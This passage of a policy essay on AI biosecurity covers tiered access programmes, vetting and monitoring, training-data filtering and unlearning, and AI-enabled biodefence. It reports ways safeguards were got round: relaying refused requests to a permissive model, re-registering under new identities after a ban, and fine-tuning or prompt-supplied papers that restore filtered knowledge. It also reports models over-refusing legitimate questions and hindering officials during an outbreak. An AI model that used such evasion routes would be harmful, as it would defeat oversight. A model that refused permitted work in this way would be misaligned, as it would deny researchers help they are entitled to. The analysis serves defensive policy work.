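|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | A very small set of the most dangerous topics, such as evading DNA screening | Nobody except specially vetted safety testers | 249 |
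| Biomedical dual-use research | Methods that scientists need but others could misuse, such as general virus engineering | Verified scientists whose institutions oversee them | 149 |
| Related Biology | Ordinary biology, and general facts about dangerous subjects | Everyone | 144 |

Under these rules, a verified virologist would gain access only to the middle category, which contains 149 (37%) of the 398 questions that models should refuse to answer for the general public. Marshall and colleagues also label questions about pathogens on official control lists, so that a company can withhold those answers even from verified users.

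Wybitul would require stricter checks for more dangerous information. In his example, anyone can ask about basic biology, gene-editing protocols require an identity check, and detailed questions about the surfaces of viruses require a biosafety certificate. The identity check mainly deters misuse and leaves a record for investigators. To draw up the categories, experts would list each piece of knowledge a dangerous project requires, then judge how often each has a harmless use. Wybitul admits that this may not work for a project made up entirely of knowledge that harmless research also needs.

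Both schemes depend on a classifier sorting requests correctly. Marshall and colleagues tested 52 models and found that most answered every question on one of the most dangerous topics, which the researchers keep secret. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best record on dangerous questions, refusing 96.4% of them, but it also refused about 24% of the questions that everyone should be able to ask. Most of those were harmless questions close to sensitive subjects. A student shouldn't have to prove their identity to get answers to such questions, so these refusals call for a more precise classifier.

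### From application to suspension

OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* describes the later steps for organisations applying to use the company's general models for biology. OpenAI checks who the applicant is, whether they may apply on the organisation's behalf, and whether the research fits the organisation's mission. Approval covers only the uses described in the application, such as vaccine development, diagnostics or supervised teaching.

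The organisation also confirms on the form that it has ways to report misconduct, controls against malicious insiders, and a named person who monitors use of the programme. It must tell OpenAI about suspected misuse within 24 hours. If someone uses its credentials in breach of the terms, it must cover OpenAI's resulting liabilities to third parties. Much of this relies on the organisation's own declarations. OpenAI can ask for documents, but a badly run organisation can give the same answers as a well-run one. Liability gives organisations a reason to be careful, at least if they have enough money to lose.

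The company still has to monitor how users use their access after granting it. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* states that customers must by default let the company retain their data for 30 days for safety monitoring. Wybitul suggests varying the response to a restricted request. The system could tell an unverified user which check to pass, or log the exchange and hold the answer for review if the classifier is unsure.

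The last step is withdrawing access. OpenAI can suspend access without a refund, and Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) allows the company to warn users, or to slow, suspend or end their use. But a banned user may come back. Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* describes a platform that relayed requests to Claude from a region where Anthropic did not offer it, and passed the requests Claude refused to a more permissive model. Anthropic banned the accounts, and the operator later regained access under new identities. Inventing a research institute with staff and a publication record is much harder than inventing a person, which is a good reason to approve organisations instead of individuals.

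### The programmes that exist

In 2025, companies mostly granted this kind of access as exceptions for selected customers. Anthropic let some users bypass its classifiers after staff reviewed their legitimacy, compliance with its policies and information security. OpenAI limited its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* to selected institutions that already had contracts with the company, and acknowledged that its standard safeguards caused "high friction" for some researchers.

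OpenAI built a larger system in 2026. In April it introduced its life-science model, GPT-Rosalind, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model to help governments*. On 29 May it launched the Rosalind Biodefense programme, as The AI Track's *OpenAI Launches Rosalind Biodefense to Expand AI Use in Pandemic Preparedness* reports. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* says the company pays for vetted developers to use the model in defensive tools, and separately gives access to selected health and biodefence agencies of the US and allied governments. Early partners included Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development. Qualified teams anywhere in the world can apply, but only for work on biological defence. A cancer laboratory would have to apply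 for ordinary access to GPT-Rosalind or for trusted access to the general models.

Anthropic opened its programme later. In August 2026, its most capable model still blocked life-science research tasks, according to Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*. The Life Sciences Verification Program now gives approved scientists versions of Mythos, Opus and Sonnet with looser biology safeguards. It was invitation-only in early September, according to IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 · Claude Mythos 5.1*, but by November life scientists could apply.

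Google DeepMind's position is less clear. Marshall and colleagues do not describe a separate way for vetted biologists to access its models. The change they observed at Google applied to all users. Between May and July 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on questions it should refuse rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, and it answered almost as many harmless questions as before.

Tiers are harder to introduce for biological design tools, many of which come from universities. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a commentary by an academic at the University of Virginia, describes a Nuclear Threat Initiative framework with four levels of risk and checks that range from none to institutional oversight and documents for each project. The academic doubts that many laboratories will adopt it, because promotion committees reward scientists for releasing their tools openly and a laboratory that controls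 access has to keep paying to host the tool. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) cites a survey of leading biological tools in which 61.5% of those rated potentially dangerous were fully open-source. Developers can no longer restrict access to those versions.

### What tiers recover and whom they let in

Wybitul argues that no legitimate user is worse off if a company asks for verification only where it would otherwise refuse. Users can still accept the refusal, as they do now, or they can apply for access. The gap between GPT-Rosalind-6's refusals and those of OpenAI's general model suggests that the gain from access can be large.

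That gain goes to a small group of scientists. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 scores 74.6% on a general test of scientific research tasks, and the less restricted Mythos 5.2 scores 75.3%. Most scientists would therefore gain almost nothing from verification. Anthropic reports only a Mythos score, 85.1%, for protein design, where Fable's safeguards intervene.

Loosening safeguards for approved users also adds some risk. If a company opens restricted material to 10,000 verified scientists and one of them is malicious, that person gets material that a block on everyone would have withheld. Wybitul thinks strict verification would deter the overwhelming majority of adversaries, but the few who pass will mostly be trained people in working laboratories, who are the most likely to turn good advice into a weapon.

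An access tier reduces risk directly when it covers material that a company now gives to anyone. Attackers would then need credentials to ask a series of innocent-looking questions. Wybitul estimates that even a crude rule requiring verification for every query about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. The burden would be smaller than that figure suggests, because users verify themselves once, while a false refusal can recur with every question.

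The OpenAI and Anthropic programmes mainly loosen restrictions, so they contribute to safety indirectly. A company that can send virologists to a vetted service is under less pressure to weaken the safeguards on its public service.

Chan and colleagues warn that insiders can get past verification, authorisation and monitoring. Several of the users in Anthropic's 2026 misuse cases might have passed an institutional check. Business Standard reports that one case involved a grant application from a state-associated laboratory with high-containment facilities. Another applicant described researchers as civilians, though the work was linked to a military institute. A third user exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning bird flu research. Classifiers blocked that user from Anthropic's most capable models, and the company judged that Claude gave only limited help.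 Claude might have helped more if an access tier had approved the researcher.

Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* reports that Anthropic found about 35 potentially concerning research efforts in 30 days of activity and could not be certain of the users' intentions. Knowing a scientist's name and employer makes it easier to hold them responsible afterwards, but it doesn't reveal what they plan to do. A company can limit the damage by approving a specific project and investigating when the scientist's questions move away from it. This would also help against stolen or shared accounts, which are more valuable to an attacker when their safeguards are looser.

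### Staff, privacy and exclusion

Wybitul estimates that existing commercial services can check a user's identity for a one-time cost of less than $2. Judging an institution and its research takes much more work. If 10,000 laboratories applied and each application took three hours to review, the company would need about 15 full-time reviewers for a year. Some of them would have to know enough biology to recognise an implausible project.

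Delay matters most during an outbreak, when a health agency may need an answer the same day. Claude's restrictions hindered US officials during the hantavirus outbreak. To avoid this, the officials would have needed approval before the outbreak began. Companies can save time by vetting public-health agencies in advance and agreeing on an emergency contact with them.

Logs create a privacy problem because they connect a named person to research that may be unpublished or commercially valuable. Anthropic is developing a system that would monitor conversations inside the customer's own storage. Until it is available, the exception Anthropic describes to its 30-day retention rule is for certain cybersecurity customers. Shorter retention would protect researchers' privacy but make slow misuse harder to detect. The bird flu user's work lasted several weeks, so even a 30-day record might not have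 shown all of it.

Small laboratories may struggle to meet the conditions. A start-up with three scientists may lack the staff that a university can call on to watch for insider threats and advise on liability. Wybitul notes that some countries do not issue the certificates a company might require, and recommends manual approval for researchers there. Governments can also exclude people. DIGIT reports that US export controls, since lifted, required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

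Money is the easiest of these barriers to remove. Rosalind Biodefense is free to those it accepts, and Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* offers 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions to scientists worldwide. But a subscription doesn't replace vetting, so a qualified scientist in a poor country could have a free account and still be unable to use it for virology. Excluding such people harms safety as well as fairness, since they may turn to an open-weight model that nobody monitors.

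### Figures that would test the programmes

OpenAI's application page and Anthropic's page for Mythos 5.2 give neither approval times nor numbers of rejected applicants. Both companies could publish how many organisations apply, how long the typical and slowest decisions take, and how many applicants they reject, broken down by country, size and reason. A high rejection rate could reflect careful or unfair vetting, so independent reviewers could re-examine a random sample of rejected applications and count how many came from legitimate laboratories. Researchers could measure how much usefulness a tier recovers by giving approved scientists the same tasks with the public model and the less restricted one.

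Misuse is harder to measure because it should be rare. If 300 approved organisations went a year without an incident, the true rate could still be as high as about 1% a year, since the upper 95% confidence limit is roughly three divided by the number of organisations. The true rate could be higher still if some misuse went undetected.

Companies could test their vetting by attacking it, as they already do with their classifiers. Testers could apply on behalf of invented laboratories and try to use borrowed credentials. With an institution's consent, they could also insert suspicious but harmless conversations into an approved account, then record how many the monitors notice and how long they take to suspend access.

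## Removing dangerous knowledge during training

Removing dangerous knowledge during training matters most for open-weight models, because developers can do it before release, whereas classifiers and access tiers do not work once people have downloaded the model. It also has some value for closed models, since neither a thief who copies the weights nor a user who finds a jailbreak can extract what the model never learned.

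### Sorting the training text

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed public test of data filtering. The researchers had more than 400 million documents to check, according to a summary, also titled *Deep Ignorance*, by EleutherAI, one of the research groups behind the study. They therefore started with a screen that needed very little computing power. A language model drew up a list of about 6,000 terms typical of papers on sensitive biology, and a simple program looked for those terms in every document. About 92% of the documents contained fewer than two of them and went straight into the training text.

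A word search can't distinguish a paper on altering a virus from a news story about an outbreak, so the researchers trained a small classifier on about 198,000 examples to check whether each flagged document covered the sensitive material. Documents it cleared could go back into the training data. The researchers then trained all the models on the same amount of text, using replacements or some repetition to make up for what the filters had removed.

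The researchers compared two filters. The strong filter removed every flagged document without the review, which took out 8.42% of the documents in the main training set and 9.36% in a smaller, higher-quality set used at the end of training. The weak filter worked the same way on the main set but included the review for the smaller set, where it removed only 4.96% of the documents.

The classifier needed about 0.83% of the computing power that went into training. The share would be smaller for a larger model, because the computing power needed for filtering grows with the amount of text, while that needed for training also grows with the size of the model. The same filter on the same text would take less than 0.01% for a model 100 times as large.

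### How the filtered models held up

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words), with and without filtering. They measured the effect with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Some of the answers are easy to guess, and always choosing the longest one scores 46%, compared with 25% by chance. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a harder version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others.

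The filtered models scored about as well as random guessing on the harder version. On the multiple-choice version, they scored below the unfiltered model but kept more of their ability than models protected by circuit breaking, which scrambles a trained model's internal processing of harmful subjects.

The filters had little effect on scores in general knowledge, common sense, reading, and high-school and college biology, though EleutherAI reports a slight drop in general knowledge with the strong filter. But the researchers left virology and medical genetics out of their test of harmless biology because those subjects overlap with WMDP-Bio, so the study doesn't show how much less useful a filtered model would be to a vaccine researcher.

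To imitate an attacker, the researchers then trained the models further, a process known as fine-tuning, on papers about the sensitive subjects. After 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, the filtered models had improved but still scored below the unfiltered one. Earlier protections had lasted several hundred steps at most. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text undid circuit breaking but taught the filtered models nothing dangerous. The researchers also taught models false biology to make an attacker's job harder, but this often raised the models' scores on the sensitive questions.

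The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips. At a rental price of $4 an hour per chip, that would be $136, so the cost of computing power would stop almost nobody. Good training material is harder to get. Building the WMDP tests and datasets cost more than $200,000, and O'Brien and colleagues think an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and expert help to assemble comparable material. EleutherAI therefore claims that filtering makes a model resistant to tampering, but doesn't expect it to withstand unlimited training on good data.

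### Dangerous information in the prompt

Filtering worked much less well when the researchers supplied the missing information in the prompt. They wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and tested the models with and without the relevant abstract. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstract, but did nearly as well as the unfiltered model when given it. Circuit breaking stopped models from using the abstract, so the two methods complement each other. However, no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

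O'Brien and colleagues played this down in 2025, arguing that someone who can find the right paper can read it without a model. By autumn 2026, O'Brien worried that their paper had made filtering look too good, and that he had relied too much on his experience of the chatbots of summer 2025. He could already program, yet he found AI agents enormously useful for running his experiments. He now thinks aggressive filtering may work for a while but will fail as models improve. He wants developers of open-weight models to invest in ways to stop a model from reasoning about a dangerous subject even when the user supplies the facts.

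The Active Site trial supports his change of mind. All the participants had internet access, but many still chose the wrong materials or method. An agent that could find the right papers and apply them correctly would help such people in ways the papers alone did not, even if it had learned none of the biology in training.

The same weakness could be useful in a closed model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could train one filtered model and connect it to a database of sensitive knowledge only when a trusted scientist is using it.

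### Anthropic's experiment

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, reported a smaller effect at Anthropic. After they filtered text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of the training data, the model's accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed 2.9 of the 8.7 points the model had scored above chance, which is the 33% reduction Anthropic announced. Performance on harmless tasks, including chemistry and biology, did not drop significantly. But the unfiltered model knew little about these weapons, so the experiment is weak evidence of how filtering would affect a model with expert knowledge. The researchers also did not test whether fine-tuning would restore what the filter removed.

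They also compared several filters, and a large model following written rules was the most accurate on labelled examples. But when they added it as a second check, the trained model had slightly more harmful knowledge than one trained on unfiltered text. The labelled examples came from a language model, and real documents may have been too different from them. A developer therefore can't rely on a filter's test score and has to train a model on the filtered text to find out how well the filter works.

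### Why unlearned knowledge comes back

Unlearning looks more convenient because a company can apply it to a finished model. One common method, representation misdirection, pushes the model's internal responses to a dangerous subject towards random values while keeping its responses to other subjects the same. The model stops giving useful answers about the dangerous subject but keeps much of the structure that produced them. A little fine-tuning can restore those answers, whereas a model trained on filtered data has to learn the subject from the beginning.

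*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways of removing biology from small models of 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. It measures how much fine-tuning each model needed to match one that had learned biology normally.

| Method | Fine-tuning steps | Tokens of biology text |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning after training | 50 | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology articles | 325 | 85 million |
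| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

### Storing knowledge where it can be deleted

Shilov and colleagues proposed selective gradient masking, which keeps the dangerous text in the training set but controls where the model stores what it learns. Training normally adjusts all of a model's parameters after each batch of text. With this method, the developer reserves a small group of parameters for the unwanted subject, in this case biology. Text labelled as biology can change only the reserved group. That group is switched off when the model trains on text that is clearly about something else. Text with no clear label changes all the parameters as usual. After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero, which removes most of the model's knowledge of biology.

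The method tolerates labelling mistakes better than filtering does. Once the reserved parameters have specialised in a subject, unlabelled text on that subject also changes mostly those parameters. Shilov and colleagues tested this by leaving 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled in a bilingual model's training data, then removing Spanish from the model. The model kept only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, or about 0.7% of the unlabelled text. On Wikipedia, the method removed more biology than strict filtering did and kept more knowledge of neighbouring subjects. It also slowed general learning by the equivalent of 5% or 6% of the training compute.

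*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with a separate, removable module for each sensitive subject. The model had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language, so one training run produced 16 possible combinations of knowledge. A company could keep the virology module for approved laboratories and delete it from the copy it releases to the public. If it filtered the training data instead, it would have to train a new model for each version.

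The modules also helped when labels were missing, but the model still kept much of the unwanted knowledge. With half the training text unlabelled, removing the modules left the model predicting text on the unwanted subjects about as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through its training. With filtering, the figure was 85%. According to Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, the company collaborated on the research but has not used the method in any Claude model and isn't sure it ever will.

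Developers can also combine filtering with training that makes the model worse at the subject. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tested this in *DETER*, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the medical documents they had removed. At about one billion parameters, an attacker needed 2.09 million tokens of medical papers to make this model's predictions as good as an unfiltered model's, compared with 0.10 million for filtering alone. The advantage grew from threefold in their smallest model to twentyfold in their largest.

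But 2.09 million tokens is only about 300 papers, if a paper averages 7,000 tokens, and far less than the 300 million tokens that O'Brien and colleagues' models withstood. The two studies measured different things, though, and a model may learn to predict the wording of medical papers long before it can answer questions about them. Until researchers agree on a common test, a claim that a model resists a certain amount of fine-tuning means little unless readers know how resistance was measured.

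### Restricting new pathogen data

The developers of two leading biological design tools, ESM3 and Evo 2, also filtered certain viral data out of training, which made both tools worse at tasks involving those viruses. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) report in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* that some of their team then fine-tuned Evo 2 on viruses that infect people, which improved its predictions about those viruses. Filtering an open tool therefore gives lasting protection only if the missing data is hard to obtain.

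Bloomfield and colleagues propose restricting some of that data before AI developers can get it. Their Biosecurity Data Levels would apply only to newly created data and would leave almost all biological data open.

| Level | New data it covers, in general terms | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Nearly all biological data | Open |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access with logs |
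| BDL-2 | Traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals, such as which species they infect | Verified identity |
| BDL-3 | Traits of viruses likely to infect people, such as how easily they spread | Approval of the intended use |
| BDL-4 | Variants of possible pandemic viruses with enhanced traits | Screening in advance |

At the two highest levels, scientists would send their programs to a secure computing centre and take away only checked results. An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules, which would apply to private laboratories as well as those with government grants. Scientists would have guaranteed deadlines for decisions and a right of appeal. During a serious outbreak, the government would lift restrictions on data about the pathogen responsible, because health agencies need to share it quickly.

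The proposal is based on the assumption that laboratory measurements of what a virus does are especially useful for training dangerous tools. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that several models already predict viral fitness from genetic sequences alone. If larger models can do this well, restricting new measurements will do less to prevent dangerous tools. Existing public sequences will stay available under any version of the plan, and scientists could move their work to a country without such rules. Still, new pathogen data takes money and expertise to produce, so a restriction on it would be harder to get around than one on computer code. Laboratories and governments would do most of the work, so the restriction would require very little of an AI company.

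### Objections to filtering

The evidence so far suggests that filtering works better on larger models. Roland and colleagues trained models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters and found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with size. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and phrases instead of whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, learned only as much medicine as an unfiltered model would with about one 7,000th of the computing power. Filtering might still work less well on models that reason better, because they could reconstruct some of the missing biology from textbooks.

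Roland and colleagues suspect that small models improve on every subject mainly by learning how language works, while larger ones depend more on facts that the filter has removed. But these studies measured how well models predict text about a subject. Nobody has published a test of whether a leading model, which can reason about a problem for hours while searching the web, can reconstruct filtered biology.

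Filtering also removes useful biology. Shilov and colleagues point out that when O'Brien's filter is set to catch 98% of the target documents, 56% of the documents it removes are harmless. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, filtering out medicine raised the error on biology questions by about a third as much as on medical ones. A more precise filter would reduce this loss but could not eliminate it, because vaccine researchers and attackers need some of the same facts. A laboratory could restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning an open-weight model on its own papers, but an attacker could do the same.

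Filtering mistakes are also hard to fix after training. A company can loosen an overcautious classifier when customers complain, as Anthropic did with Fable. If a filter removed too much, the company can try to teach the model the missing biology, but it may have to repeat part of an expensive training run. If the filter removed too little, its remaining option is unlearning, which is easy to reverse. Larger models may also need more accurate filters. Shilov and colleagues cite research on deliberately planted documents, which found that the number needed to influence a model stays roughly constant as the model grows.

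These objections are stronger for closed models than for open-weight ones. If a company already has good classifiers on a closed model, filtering adds little protection unless someone steals the model or finds a jailbreak, and it removes some of the biology knowledge that approved scientists want. Open-weight models have no better technical safeguard, so even a filter that only stops people without data or skill may be worth the lost knowledge.

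### A test on a leading model

A convincing test would compare two versions of a leading model that differ only in whether they learned the dangerous material. Training such a model twice would be extremely expensive, but a single run with removable modules could produce an approximate pair, one with the module and one without. The researchers would first have to check on smaller models that deleting a module has the same effect as filtering the training data. Both versions would also need the later training that turns a raw model into a useful assistant, because Roland and colleagues don't know whether that training strengthens or weakens the separation between the dangerous knowledge and the rest of the model.

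The test would have to measure practical help. The filtered and unfiltered models would both attempt problems like those in SecureBio's virology test, with web search and plenty of time to reason, and novices would use each model for harmless laboratory work. If web search let the filtered model do nearly as well as the unfiltered one, the filter would offer little protection against anyone with an internet connection. Vaccine and diagnostics researchers would also have to try both models on their own work, including the virology that O'Brien and colleagues left out.

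Independent testers would then try to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered model and supplying papers in the prompt at the same time. They would report how much money, data and expert time they needed to succeed. The filter would stop most novices if defeating it took $100,000 and a virologist's help, but very few if it took only $500 and public papers. However well the filter works, an attacker can instead use an unfiltered open-weight model of similar ability if one is already available.

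The developer would have to run these attacks before publishing the weights. If the filter failed, the developer could still offer the model from its own servers.

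## Using AI to build biological defences

A company's classifiers, access tiers and data filtering do not stop an attacker who uses another company's model or no model at all. Defensive uses of AI still help in those cases, as well as against laboratory accidents and natural outbreaks.

The case for putting defence first is that it works against epidemics from any source. Suppose that attacks using one company's models account for 5% of all expected deaths from epidemics. Even perfect safeguards on those models could prevent only that 5%, while a defence that made every epidemic 10% less deadly would prevent twice as many deaths. The defence would still be useful if models turned out to give attackers very little help, because natural epidemics would still happen. A country that can contain outbreaks quickly also gives attackers less reason to start one, which is the idea behind the title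 of Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues' *Deterrence by Resilience* (2026).

The example leaves out cost, and making every epidemic 10% less deadly would cost far more than a set of classifiers. How much of that reduction an AI company could achieve depends on which parts of the work AI can speed up.

### Noticing an outbreak sooner

Early in an epidemic, the number of infections grows exponentially. If it doubles every four days, an alert that comes eight days sooner reaches officials when there are a quarter as many infections, so they can trace and isolate a larger share of infected people.

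HSToday's *UK to Launch Biothreats Radar* describes British plans for a surveillance network that monitors wastewater and air. Metagenomic sequencing can read all the genetic material in such samples, so nobody has to know in advance which pathogen to look for. OpenAI lists metagenomic sequencing among the uses it wants to support, along with combining clinical, agricultural and environmental data to find unusual patterns.

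AI would speed up only part of this process. Suppose a city samples its wastewater once a week, takes five days to transport and sequence each sample, and takes two more to analyse the results. A new virus would appear in the wastewater an average of three and a half days before the next sample, and the alert would come seven days after that sample. Using AI to make the analysis instant would save two days, but sampling daily would save three without AI.

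AI might save more time by recognising a fainter signal. If better analysis could detect a virus when one person in 4,000 was infected instead of one in 1,000, the alert would come two doublings earlier, or eight days in this example. But software cannot find a virus that left no trace in the sample, so the city might also have to pay for more sequencing.

Engineered pathogens are harder to identify because they may not closely resemble anything in a database. The start-up Radical Numerics says its model can identify both natural and AI-engineered pathogens without an internet connection, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*. If independent tests confirm this, the model would be useful in remote clinics.

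A more sensitive system may also raise more false alarms. A network that checked 1,000 sites a day, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per site, would average one false alarm a day, and officials would soon stop taking alerts seriously. Someone would have to compare each alert with other evidence, as Panjabi's White House team did with hospital data during the Cambodian bird flu case. AI could help gather that evidence, but officials would still have to decide what to do.

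### Why faster design does not mean a fast vaccine

Moderna settled the design of its COVID-19 vaccine within days of Chinese scientists publishing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020. Even instant design would have saved less than a week of the roughly eleven months that passed before US regulators authorised the vaccine.

Much of the delay came from trials. Researchers give one group a vaccine and another a placebo, then wait for enough people to fall ill to compare the two. Suppose each group has 15,000 people, 0.5% of unvaccinated people fall ill each month, and the vaccine prevents 80% of cases. Each month, the trial would record 75 cases in the placebo group and 15 in the vaccine group. Reaching a total of 180 cases would take two months, or 20 months if the disease were spreading at a tenth of that rate. AI could help researchers choose places where the disease is spreading,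 but it can't make side effects appear sooner or remove the wait between doses.

Manufacturers then need factories, materials and trained staff, health services have to deliver the doses, and people have to be willing to take them. A model might improve a factory's output, but only once the factory has been built. The UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy implementation report* lists the opening of Moderna's vaccine plant at Harwell among the past year's achievements.

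AI could save more time by helping developers choose candidates that are less likely to fail. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) notes that 90% of drug candidates fail in clinical trials. At that rate, developers test an average of ten candidates per success. If better predictions raised the success rate to 20%, they would need to test five. Vaccines have different failure rates, but the same reasoning applies. Avoiding one failure could save more time than years of improvement in design software. Developers can also do some of the work before an outbreak by testing vaccines against related viruses.

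Two official 100-day targets have different endpoints. The 100 Days Mission, an international goal that Britain supports, is to have safe and effective vaccines, treatments and tests available within 100 days of identifying a threat. techUK's *UK Government launches 'AI for Science Strategy'* describes a separate British target, which is to be able to develop trial-ready drugs within 100 days by 2030. Scientists could meet this second target before any patient had received the drug.

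### Protection against any airborne disease

Respirators and cleaner indoor air can work from the first day of an outbreak, because nobody needs to know which pathogen is spreading to use them. Suppose each infected person infects two others on average. If respirators cut transmission by 30% and air filters cut the remainder by another 30%, the average falls to 0.98 and the epidemic starts to shrink. Real reductions would depend on how many people wore respirators and where infections occurred.

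OpenAI's biodefence plan includes both measures and suggests that AI could speed up their development and use. But most of the work is making, buying and installing equipment, so free access to a model would help much less than it would with vaccine design. An AI company that wanted to put this kind of defence first would mostly have to give money.

### The UK AI Biosecurity Lab

On 24 October 2026, Britain announced the largest joint project of this kind, the AI Biosecurity Lab. The lab will be an independent non-profit and will start by working to detect biological threats earlier and develop vaccines and treatments faster. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer published the government's description of the lab, including each partner's contribution. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announces another £65 million for surveillance and medical countermeasures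 outside the lab.

| Contributor | Amount | Form |
|---|---|---|
| UK government | £100 million | Public money |
| OpenAI | £100 million | Computing and model credits, with access to its most capable relevant models |
| Anthropic | Up to £100 million | Model credits, model access and technical support |
| Google DeepMind | No sum given | Research by its staff, and possibly model access |
| Basecamp Research, a British company | No sum given | Biological AI models and expertise |

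The £300m figure in Paul's *UK to build £300m AI 'biosecurity lab' to defend against future pandemics* combines public money with the companies' commitments. But the companies are not contributing cash, as Stan (2026) points out in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*, and the lab can't use model credits to pay a technician or buy a sequencing machine. The government also does not divide Anthropic's share between credits and technical support, so outsiders can't tell how much staff time the lab will get.

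The lab also hopes to attract philanthropic money, and will work with Britain's medicines regulator on preparing for emergencies and on rules for AI-designed medicines. If regulators agree in advance on what evidence they will need, they might save time that faster design cannot. The government had not yet named the lab's scientific advisers when it announced the project. Ben Spencer, the opposition's spokesman on AI, dismissed the wider AI package as a "shopping list of projects" without a strategy, according to The News International's *World's first AI-powered lab aims to prevent future pandemics*.

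### Grants, investments and results so far

The largest promises come from the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that owns 26% of OpenAI. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reports that the foundation plans to invest at least $1 billion in 2026, compared with about $7.6 million paid out in 2024. The foundation has also pledged $25 billion, over an unspecified period, to health and "AI resilience", which includes preparing for natural and AI-enabled biological threats. It has not announced how much will go to biological defence.

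In September 2026 the foundation announced more than $125 million in grants for public scientific datasets, on subjects from molecules to epidemiology. Mahajan and Trefethen expect that many medical advances will need new observations as well as better models. The grants support general health research, and only part of it is likely to help against epidemics.

Spending aimed directly at biosecurity is smaller. OpenAI joined two venture-capital firms in a $30 million investment in Valthos, a biodefence company, according to Particle News' *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense program and GPT-Rosalind model*. OpenAI's own share is not public. The Nuclear Threat Initiative is also a recipient of a $1 million OpenAI fund for 14 policy projects, according to Chalfant's (2026) *OpenAI funds new think tank projects*. That averages about $71,000 per project.

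AI companies also provide support through access or staff time. Fourth Eon Biosecurity, one of the developers with free access through OpenAI's Rosalind Biodefense programme, is building software that screens DNA orders by what a sequence does, which could help detect redesigned sequences that aren't on any list. Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs have more than 15 partnerships with governments, scientists and biosecurity groups, according to The Next Web's *Google DeepMind launched an AI biosecurity programme to fight biological threats*.

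OpenAI's announcement of Rosalind Biodefense describes its partners' plans but gives no measured results. The most immediate test is Ebola. *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations is using GPT-Rosalind in its work on a strain that has no licensed vaccine. The epidemic in the Democratic Republic of Congo has killed more than 4,500 people, according to The News International. If the model brought a usable vaccine even a few weeks closer, that benefit would be much easier to demonstrate than the prevention of a hypothetical attack.

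### Slow defences and fast releases

A company can give millions of people a more capable model in one day, while defences often take years to build. The UK government's *Greater security delivered for the British people* announced £1 billion in June 2025 for a National Biosecurity Centre, an animal-disease campus in Surrey. The centre should begin operating in the 2033–34 financial year, according to Ngày Nay's *Chính phủ Anh đầu tư 1 tỷ bảng xây dựng trung tâm*, so money spent on it would not protect against a model released in 2027.

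Supporters of defence can reply that slow construction is a reason to start early. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, calls for several layers of defence before AI-enabled weapons become undeniably advanced. Some measures, such as stockpiling respirators or improving the software in an existing surveillance network, are also much quicker than building a laboratory. These are reasons to fund defence now, but not to fund it instead of safeguards. Until the defences exist, safeguards may be the only protection a company can put in place by the release date.

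### Whether attackers have the advantage

AI may also help attackers more than defenders. In *Biosecurity Strategy*, Scharfman and Strahle (2026) argue that AI assistance and biological design tools can improve as quickly as computing does, while factories, hospitals and ventilation systems cannot. Defenders also have to protect whole populations without knowing which pathogen is coming, while an attacker needs only one that works.

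A 2025 report by the US National Academies found no AI tool that could design a new virus, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity*. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute have since used AI to design complete genomes, 16 of which became working viruses. These viruses infect bacteria, not people, and doctors might one day use similar ones to treat infections, so the same advance could help both attackers and defenders.

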